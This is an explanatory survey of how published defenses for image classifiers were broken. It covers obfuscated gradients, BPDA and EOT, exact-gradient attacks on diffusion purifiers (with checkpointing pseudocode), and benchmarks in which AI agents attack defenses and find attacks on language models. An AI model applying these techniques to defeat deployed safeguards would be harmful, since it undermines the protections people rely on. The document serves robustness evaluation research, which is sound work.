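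Obscurity depends on both the model and the attack. The guided denoiser's obscurity to PGD through both networks is zero, because that attack finds an adversarial example wherever one exists. A low value doesn't mean a defense is good. JPEG compression at quality 75 has an obscurity of only 15 points to oblivious PGD, because even that attack left it with 15% accuracy.

Nobody can compute the obscurity of an unbroken defense exactly, but Uesato and colleagues argue that one can often predict it by asking whether the attack would find adversarial examples if there were any. An attack on the bare classifier would not, since even a perfect search would be solving a different problem. Uesato and colleagues used this reasoning to pick defenses they expected to be obscured, and stronger attacks then brought the accuracy of every one of them close to zero.

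### Nine defenses from one conference

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defense papers accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof.

| Defense | Data | Perturbation budget | Accuracy under their attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
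| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.005 (root-mean-square) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | 0.005 (root-mean-square) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
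| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues concluded that the first seven defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and they count six of those as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. "Completely" slightly overstates the result for PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy under attack. Defense-GAN's 55% may also overstate its robustness. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generative network itself could produce, so a perfect version of the defense would have passed them on unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly, so it sometimes alters them by accident.

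Local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input is placed among its neighbors, doesn't fit the pattern well. Its designers proposed it for detecting adversarial images, not as a defense. Athalye and colleagues evaded it with images that made the classifier very confident in the wrong answer, which they computed using only the original classifier.

The two defenses whose claims survived both train the network on adversarial images. Cascade adversarial training takes some of those images from an earlier network. Its claim survived partly because it was modest, with a reported accuracy of about 16% under a strong attack.

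Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues is the more useful contrast. If bad gradients had been weakening PGD, the gradient-free attack SPSA should have lowered accuracy further, but on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence far from conclusive, since both attacks could be missing the same adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues also point out that training only on perturbations with a per-pixel limit gives little protection against attacks that limit perturbation size in another way.

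Adding a purifier to adversarial training can make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% at a perturbation size of 0.031, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The network had been trained against a weaker attack introduced with the defense, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

### Five warning signs

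Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect that the attack is too weak. Most of them would be impossible if every attack found the worst perturbation within its budget.

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can reach any image that a single step can, and it corrects its direction on the way. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck in a local maximum of the loss.
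2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. An attacker who knows the model could always ignore that knowledge and run the black-box attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed this sign in its own paper, with 67% accuracy on images made for another network and 80% under the white-box attack.
3. An attack with no size limit doesn't succeed every time. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every photograph into the same uniform gray. The classifier then has to give them all the same answer, which is right for only one in 1,000 of the ImageNet validation images.
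4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Random noise is a very inefficient attack. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget, and a working gradient attack should already have succeeded wherever one of them does.
5. A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the budget grows. Long before the image turns gray it should fall a lot.

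In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used the third sign to help break a detector for adversarial speech recordings. The detector's designers had tried a sensible attack with no limit on distortion, but it sometimes failed. Tramèr and colleagues took this as proof of a mistake somewhere, implemented much the same attack, and succeeded every time. They needed a median distortion of 46 units on a 16-bit scale, compared with 41 without the detector.

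These signs are better at exposing a bad evaluation than at confirming a good one. Nearly all of them compare one attack with another, so they don't help when all the attacks are weak in the same way. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defense did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns the noise strength during adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it passed all five checks. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet categories, then attacked both versions with ten-step PGD. For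 the noisy networks, they also averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise. The table gives accuracy at 4/255 for three ways of sharing the noise strength among the weights.

| Network | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 50.9% | no random draws |
| One strength per layer | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| One strength per channel | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| One strength per weight | 63.4% | 48.0% |

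The noise appeared to raise robust accuracy by about 10 points or more, but under the better attack it lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. A vision transformer trained on all 1,000 categories showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Its robust accuracy was 27.2% without noise, 31.1% with noise, and 25.9% with noise under EOT.

Noise can pass the checks, probably because it weakens the gradient without making it useless. Ten noisy steps still do better than one, and a larger budget still helps the attack. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks, but concede that even this might not catch every case. They relied on the original paper's claim that the defense passes instead of rerunning all five checks on their own networks. Still, the drop under EOT is hard to explain except by obfuscated gradients.

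### The case for weaker attackers

Guo and colleagues thought it crucial that the attacker can't see the random numbers a defense draws at test time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide written by attackers and defenders together, accepts a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. However, Athalye and colleagues broke such defenses without seeing the actual draws, because their attacks needed only the distribution of the random numbers.

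The second argument, that outsiders rarely have a system's weights in practice, doesn't justify testing against an attacker unaware of the defense. Someone with no access to a photo service's classifier could still guess that it compresses or denoises uploads.

Athalye and Carlini explain that Carlini and Wagner defined the oblivious attacker in 2017 as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses failed even against it. They add that many published defenses already withstood such attacks, so another one that did was little progress. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and his co-authors regret that the 2017 paper didn't make its purpose explicit, and discourage researchers from citing it to support this threat model.

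The guide allows for defenses with limited aims, noting that a spam filter whose attackers can't see the model calls for a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. It also holds attackers to the defender's stated limits, so an attack that uses a larger perturbation than the defense claims to resist does not break it. Liao and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both used the word "white-box" in their papers, so the 0% results contradicted their claims. If they had claimed only robustness to oblivious attackers, the results would have shown that the claim was worth little, but would not have contradicted it.

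The third argument was that attacks would take too much computation. Cihang Xie and colleagues relied on it for random resizing, and the PixelDefend paper dismissed attacks on the full system partly for this reason. Attacks on both defenses turned out to be feasible. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to, for example, fewer than several thousand steps.

Cryptography also relies on attacks requiring a lot of computation, so the argument isn't wrong in principle. But a longer key can multiply the attacker's work by an enormous factor while adding little to the defender's. The random purifiers offered no comparable advantage, since averaging over ten draws is a manageable tenfold increase in the computation for each step of an attack.

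### Stronger evaluations, and defenses that still failed

The 2019 guide turned these lessons into a checklist. Evaluators should state what the attacker knows, attack the complete system, plot accuracy against the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero, and check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't change the result. The ten-step results for the CRDR codec would have failed the last check. The guide also recommends at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only the predicted label. It asks for the release of code and trained weights as well. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as attacking them.

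Another recommendation is to count an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, so a table listing them separately would suggest that the defense keeps half its accuracy. But an attacker can choose the better attack for each image, so the correct figure is 0%.

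The guide describes its checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and warns that following it blindly will probably do harm. Tramèr and colleagues soon provided evidence for this warning. By their count, the share of defense papers with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They chose 13 defenses from leading conferences, almost all tested with adaptive attacks, and broke every one using known techniques.

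One of the 13, ME-Net, closely resembles total variation minimization. It randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image using methods that fill in missing matrix entries. Its designers tested it using BPDA with several random restarts and reported that the defense was sound. But restarts don't help if every step follows the gradient for a single random mask. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Tramèr and colleagues reproduced 35% accuracy with BPDA alone, then reduced accuracy to 15% by averaging each gradient over 40 masks. A version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone.

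Cleaning the image seems to have contributed little to the remaining 15%. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the purifier and attacked only the classifier, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier itself slightly robust.

A different averaging mistake affected the evaluation of mixup inference, a defense that blends the input with other images and averages the predictions. Its designers ran several attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations, but the average of several failed perturbations usually fails too. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, and accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defense. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defenses.

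### A recent defense and a test with a known answer

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", which gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, subtracts each layer's highest score and each category's highest score, then keeps a middle-ranked score for each category so that no single layer dominates. The defense did well against AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks. Perturbations designed to make the network predict a category also looked like that category, which is common in robust networks.

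In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking in the defense. They improved the attack one change at a time, using 100 test images from each dataset and a perturbation bound of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
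| PGD on a copy with a plain mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a mean in both the forward and backward passes, then testing the finished images on the real system. The same kind of full replacement had worked badly against thermometer encoding, so the rule that a stand-in should be used only in the backward pass has exceptions. The interpretable perturbations were also poor evidence of robustness, because although robust networks often have them, a network with little robustness can have them too.

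Zhang and colleagues also applied a test that avoids the main weakness of the five warning signs. The evaluator retrains the last layer of the defended network so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. If the attack doesn't find one, the attack is too weak. The original evaluation passed this test on only 60% of images. The test would also be a good check for purifiers, because it compares the attack with a known answer instead of with another attack that might share its flaws.

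Attackers make mistakes as well. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack in stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output rather than from the original image, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the limit. After Fort found the error, the team saved the adversarial images from the corrected PGD attack to disk and checked them with a separate program that only evaluates the defense.

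Image classifiers are the easy case for this kind of testing. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small perturbations as a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved, and argue that evaluation has become harder as research has moved to language models. A wrong label is easy to recognize, whereas "harmful" text has no formal definition. Prompts have no natural size limit, so researchers can't plot robustness against an increasing perturbation budget. Text is also discrete, which weakens gradient attacks. They acknowledge the reply that researchers are now working on the real problem instead of a convenient one, but doubt that a field can measure progress on vague problems when it has made so little on precise ones.

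### AI agents that attack defenses

Attacks on image defenses can be scored objectively, which makes them a convenient test for AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of published defenses, plus 24 from a Google course that rewrites defenses as clean exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its original value, which is much easier than cutting it to 0%.

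In the first tests, in March 2025, the best agent on real research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defenses. Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps, which showed where the agent failed. It got 31 defenses running in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable, found a working one-step attack for 13 and extended it to PGD for 11. Most failures at the second step involved a component with no obvious differentiable version. In one case, the agent defined the gradient as the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix, although the techniques had been public for seven years.

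The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. The ensemble broke 87% of the exercises, so untidy research code accounted for much of the remaining difficulty. Agents have improved considerably since then and could probably score much higher now. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents discovered attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes that any new defense should at least survive automated attacks of this kind.

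## Diffusion purifiers and the limits of approximated gradients

After BPDA defeated the purifiers of 2018, designers of new ones adopted it as the standard test. But BPDA is a weak attack on purifiers that redraw the image with a generative model, so it makes them look more robust than they are. DiffPure, the best known of these, was reported to be 41% accurate on ImageNet at 4/255. An attack with exact gradients later reduced that to about 22%.

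### A generative purifier that BPDA defeated

*PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early generative purifier for small images. It uses PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it and so gives every image a probability. Song and colleagues expected adversarial images to have low probability. Their purifier goes through the image and replaces each value with the most probable one within a small range of the input. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

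Gradients vanish over PixelDefend's long chain of predictions, but Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the chain and reduced accuracy to 9% on a classifier that scores 95% on clean images. PixelDefend was a good target for BPDA because its output always stays close to its input. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

### Adding noise and removing it

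A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier that uses such a model but starts from the attacked image.

DiffPure first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise n, up to a chosen time t* between 0 and 1:

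$$z_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;n$$

The number α shrinks from 1 toward 0 as t* grows. For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.15, where α is about 0.79 with the usual noise schedule. The noise then has a standard deviation, relative to the picture, of about 66 intensity steps out of 255, roughly 16 times a perturbation of 4/255.

The denoiser then works back to time 0 in 150 steps of 0.001. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the purifier removes a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise. The purified image goes to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

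More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the picture, so t* is a compromise. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images can only move closer together as the noise increases, but not how close they are by t*. If an attacker changes all 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 image by 4/255, the noisy clean and attacked images at t* still differ by about 27 standard deviations along the direction of the perturbation. The perturbation is invisible under the noise but still present, and whether it survives purification depends on the denoiser.

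A second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. But that bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it doesn't show that purification removes any of it.

### Why the identity is a poor stand-in

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) states that BPDA assumes purifiers bring adversarial images close to clean data. DiffPure preserves the object but generates much of the fine detail, which differs in each run. A straight-through gradient describes how to alter one particular output, including its generated texture. When the attacker applies that gradient to the input, the noise in the next run probably overwhelms most of the change.

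Lee and Kim (2023) showed in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* how misleading BPDA can be. They tested GDMP, a diffusion purifier that can use guidance to keep the purified image similar to the input. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 20 random draws per attack step. The attack in the last column uses gradients from a shortened copy of the purifier.

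| Guidance in GDMP | Clean | BPDA, 100 steps | PGD through the purifier, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The three versions look equally robust under BPDA, but the better attack shows that guidance seriously reduces robustness, presumably because a purifier that stays close to an attacked input also preserves the attack. A designer who relied on BPDA would have chosen structural similarity for its clean accuracy and had almost no robustness.

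Lee and Kim found the same problem with DISCO, a non-diffusion purifier that predicts the clean color of each pixel. Its accuracy was 47.2% under BPDA and 0% under an attack that used DISCO's own gradients.

### Three ways around the memory limit

Every step of a diffusion purifier is differentiable, so an attacker could in principle backpropagate through all of them, but doing so takes a lot of memory. Backpropagation needs the network's activations from every call, and DiffPure calls a large network 100 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 150 times for an ImageNet image. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 calls on a 40 GB GPU, even with CIFAR-10 images, and limited themselves to ten in their ImageNet experiments on the purifier's settings.

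Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and finds the gradient by solving a second equation from the output back to the input. The method recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant. But the recomputed images contain numerical errors, which affect the gradient.

Lee and Kim measured the effect of approximating gradients on a version of DiffPure whose denoising was deterministic and short enough for ordinary backpropagation. Its accuracy under attack was 70.5% with adjoint gradients and 36.0% with exact ones. The defense and the step size were the same, so about half of the apparent robustness came from how the attack computed its gradient.

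For the full DiffPure, they backpropagated through a shortened process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. This process is also an approximation, and the attack weakens as the number of steps falls. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 46.8% when the attacker used 20 denoising steps instead of 100, 50.1% with 10 and 62.9% with 4.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient without storing the inside of the network. The attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each step, then recomputes each step when the backward pass reaches it:

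```
input: noisy image z_T, denoising step D, classifier loss L, label y

for t = T down to 1:
    draw random noise n_t, then save z_t and n_t
    z_(t-1) = D(z_t, n_t)            # keep no internal values
v = gradient of L(z_0, y) at z_0

for t = 1 up to T:
    run D(z_t, n_t) again            # keep internal values this time
    v = transpose(Jacobian of D at z_t) · v
    discard the internal values
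return v multiplied by the square root of α
```

The attacker has to save the noise because the second run must repeat the first exactly. The last line accounts for the initial mixing step, whose Jacobian is the identity times √α.

For 150 steps at 256 by 256 pixels, the saved images and their noise take up only about 240 megabytes, which can be kept in main memory instead of on the GPU. But each denoising step has to run forward twice.

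Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already used checkpointing in *ADBM* to re-test DiffPure with PGD and many random draws, and judged the heavy computation worthwhile. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) combined checkpointing with a separate procedure for scoring randomized defenses. Their gradients matched those from ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

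The next table shows results for the same defense, DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. All the attacks averaged over 20 draws per step.

| Gradient | Tested by | Attack steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | Lee and Kim | 100 | 81.5% |
| Straight-through | Du, Hill and Cai | 100 | 80.4% |
| Adjoint | Lee and Kim | 200 | 74.4% |
| Shortened process | Lee and Kim | 200 | 46.8% |
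| Exact, by checkpointing | Du, Hill and Cai | 100 | 43.5% |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from replacing the adjoint and straight-through gradients with gradients from a good shortened process. Exact gradients lowered accuracy by only about three more points, though this was measured on a slightly different set of images.

Du, Hill and Cai needed 18 minutes per image with exact gradients from checkpointing, compared with 23 with the adjoint method on the same hardware. The shortened process took about four minutes, which makes it a sensible first attack.

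### When the exact gradient is the identity

An exact gradient can still be useless, as an older kind of purifier shows. An energy-based model assigns each image an energy U(x), which is low for natural images. The purifier repeatedly moves the image toward lower energy and adds noise:

$$x' = x - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x) + \eta z$$

Here η is a step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The Jacobian of one step is

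$$I - \frac{\eta^2}{2} H(x)$$

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of U. The original network used leaky ReLU units, whose response consists of two straight lines. With such units, U is made of flat pieces and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The exact Jacobian of every step is therefore the identity, and so is that of all 1,500 steps together. Backpropagating through the whole purifier gives the same gradient as ignoring it.

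Du, Hill and Cai trained a new version with smooth units to get useful second derivatives. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under an attack using exact gradients. The original's designers had reported 54.9% under BPDA.

The 6.1% figure applies only to the smooth version. An attacker facing the original version could use it in the forward pass and the smooth network in the backward pass, which would again be a form of BPDA. A good substitute gradient can therefore work better than the exact one, as it did for rounding.

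### How many random draws are enough

DiffPure samples new initial noise on every run and adds more noise at each denoising step, so gradients from two runs can point in very different directions. If the random part of each gradient is ten times as long as the part they share, the average of 20 gradients has a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the shared part.

Nie and colleagues chose 20 draws because accuracy stopped falling beyond that number, but they ran this check with adjoint gradients. Averaging reduces errors that differ between draws but not errors common to all of them, so accuracy could stop falling even though the attack was still poor.

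Part of DiffPure's apparent strength comes from randomness. In Nie and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.6%, compared with 39.9% when the denoising was deterministic. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, which is stronger than the usual white-box attacker. It concluded that diffusion purifiers mostly evade attacks through randomness and cannot remove the perturbation.

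Averaging more draws may not be the best response. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that the average can hide conflicts between draws. If brightening a pixel would fool the system on half of the draws and darkening it would fool the system on the other half, the two changes cancel out in the average and the pixel stays the same. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

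Measured robustness also depends on the scoring rule. An attacked image that fools DiffPure in only one run out of ten will usually count as a failed attack in a single test, and almost certainly in a vote over 50 runs, but an attacker who can keep resubmitting it will probably succeed. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) criticizes evaluations that test a single purification, and reports that the robustness of diffusion purifiers collapses once the evaluator allows for resubmission.

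Scoring can also overstate an attack's success. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.9% with an attack that backpropagates in segments. When Du, Hill and Cai ran that attack and purified each final image 50 times, accuracy was 61.6%. Because purification is random, stopping at the first wrong answer can count an attack as successful even if the classifier would usually label the same image correctly.

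### DiffPure on ImageNet as the attacks improved

The table shows results for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack at its default settings, and the others used PGD.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack steps | Draws per step | Images | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | 100 | 20 | 512 | 67.8% | 40.9% |
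| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened process | 20 | 20 | 512 | 71.5% | 38.7% |
| Du, Hill and Cai, 2026 | Exact | 50 | 20 | 100 | 77.0% | 22.0% |

With a wider network, WideResNet-50-2, accuracy under attack fell from 44.4% in the first evaluation to 34% in the last. Each prediction in the 2026 results is an average over 50 purifications. With one purification per image, accuracy under attack was 24% for ResNet-50 and 33% for WideResNet-50-2.

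The drop from 38.7% to 22% may not be due entirely to exact gradients, because the number of attack steps also rose from 20 to 50. The 2026 test used only 100 images, so the 22% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The original 40.9% is still well outside that range. For the wider network, the range is about 26% to 44%, so the evidence of a drop is weaker.

The images differed too. The undefended classifiers got 90% of Du, Hill and Cai's images right, well above the usual accuracy for a ResNet-50, so their sample was easier than average. Du, Hill and Cai also list 100 denoising steps, without a separate number for ImageNet, whereas Nie and colleagues' settings imply 150. If Du, Hill and Cai used 100 steps of the same size on ImageNet, their purifier added less noise than Nie and colleagues' did, and the comparison is not exact.

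Kassis and colleagues also argue that gradient attacks on these systems effectively target the diffusion model instead of the classifier, and steer the model's output toward adversarial images. DiffPure is usually said to work because its denoiser returns any input to the set of natural photographs. If they are right, this explanation fails when an attacker chooses the input.

Their strongest attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure, not how much any pixel changes. *TARO* (2026) reports that it reduced accuracy with two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, using 20 draws per step. That result doesn't belong in the table because some pixels may change by more than 4/255.

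### How recent purifiers test themselves

Lee and Kim's own purifier shows how hard the new standard is to apply. It purifies each image eight times with increasing amounts of noise, and on ImageNet it scored 42.2% against the same 20-step attack that left DiffPure with 38.7%. A full run takes 620 denoising steps, which the attack approximated with about seven. Coarser approximations gave weaker attacks on DiffPure, so the 42.2% could considerably overestimate the purifier's robustness.

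In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list 11 diffusion purifiers and mark nine as likely to run out of memory when an attacker differentiates through them. They avoided this problem by attacking one small diffusion purifier and testing the resulting images on eight other defenses. At 4/255, an average of 80.4% of the images fooled the target. Three of the targets, JPEG and two simple filters, are easy to defeat. But even if every attack on those three succeeded, the average for the other five, all diffusion purifiers, would still be about 69%, assuming that each defense counts equally.

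These attackers needed access to the classifier, which was the same throughout, but not to the purifier in front of it. So an attacker who lacks the compute for exact gradients through one purifier may do nearly as well using another of the same kind that takes less compute.

*TARO*, a purifier from May 2026, held up much better against the low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues than the purifiers that scored 0.0%. One of its tests reused images computed against a version of DiffPure, which is a useful extra check but doesn't show what an attack on TARO itself could achieve.

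*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested purifiers that protect an AI agent shopping on the web. The agent reads a page with five product photos and picks the one that matches a request. An attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change and 16 times the usual ImageNet budget.

The attack on each defense ran for 60 steps with two random draws per step. It used BPDA only for JPEG and computed exact gradients through every diffusion purifier by checkpointing. Exact gradients were practical because the main purifiers studied call the denoiser only two or four times.

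| Defense | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| One fixed noise level, two denoising steps | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Two noise levels, four denoising steps | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise in the background | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The diffusion purifiers kept far more accuracy than JPEG or plain noise, but with only 60 pages, each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 7 to 13 points.

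Lin and colleagues then checked whether 60 steps were enough. On 20 pages, they extended the attack to 180 steps and restarted it once. Accuracy with the single noise level fell from 95% to 80%, so 60 steps had not been enough. With two noise levels and four denoising steps, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95%. Using eight draws instead of two at the end made little difference to either result.

The smaller change is encouraging but not conclusive. Both starting accuracies were far higher than those in the table, so the check must have used easier pages or a weaker form of the attack. In another check on ten pages, accuracy with two noise levels rose from 70% to 75% when the budget grew from 16/255 to 24/255. This may be chance on so few pages, but accuracy that rises with the budget is also a warning sign of a masked gradient.

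### Which results have settled

DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is the best candidate for a settled result. Du, Hill and Cai measured robust accuracy of 41.8% under fixed-step PGD and 42.8% under adaptive-step PGD, both at 8/255 and averaged over 50 purifications. In an example they plot, the loss stops rising after about 20 of the 100 steps. However, the two attacks are similar and both used 20 draws per step, so they may share a weakness. An attack that selects among draws, as *DiffHammer* proposes, might lower the figure again.

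Their ImageNet result is less certain. They used 50 steps, each 2/255 or half the perturbation budget, and didn't report a longer attack or one with smaller steps. The 22% robust accuracy they measured shows that the earlier figures were too high, but the true value may be lower.

Such checks are rare mainly because they take so much computation. With 50 attack steps, 20 draws and 100 denoising steps, attacking one image takes 100,000 calls to the denoiser, another 100,000 to recompute them, and 100,000 backward passes. Lee and Kim estimated that a single CIFAR-10 experiment with just 30 denoising calls would take almost ten days on one A100 processor. A purifier that takes a lot of computation to run also takes a lot to test, so its published accuracy is more likely to come from an unfinished attack.

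### Compared with adversarial training

Nie and colleagues presented DiffPure as better than adversarial training. They reported 37.9% accuracy at 4/255 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, three points below DiffPure's 40.9%. Lee and Kim measured 39.1% for a network from the same source using 20-step PGD. Under exact gradients, DiffPure's accuracy is 22%, well below both figures for adversarial training. For the wider network, the gap is smaller, with 39.3% for adversarial training and 34% for DiffPure, and it is uncertain because the sample is small.

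Adversarially trained models have since improved. Bunzel's mean of 46.69% for the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench is more than twice DiffPure's 22%, and the 11 leading models that Räber and colleagues tested kept between 58% and 71% under PGD. Some of these models are larger and newer than a ResNet-50, so the defense method doesn't explain the whole difference. But no purifier described here has shown comparable accuracy on ImageNet under exact gradients at the same budget.

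DiffPure might still have an advantage over adversarially trained networks against attacks they were not trained on. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues tested small spatial distortions, which shift pixels instead of changing their values. DiffPure scored 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on L∞ perturbations. They used adjoint gradients in this test too, so the advantage needs to be retested with exact gradients.

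Lee and Kim found that putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it less robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the two defenses combined their strengths. One classifier had 69.0% accuracy by itself, 58.2% behind a purifier with moderate noise and 53.0% with more noise. The guided denoiser and the CRDR codec also made robust classifiers less robust.
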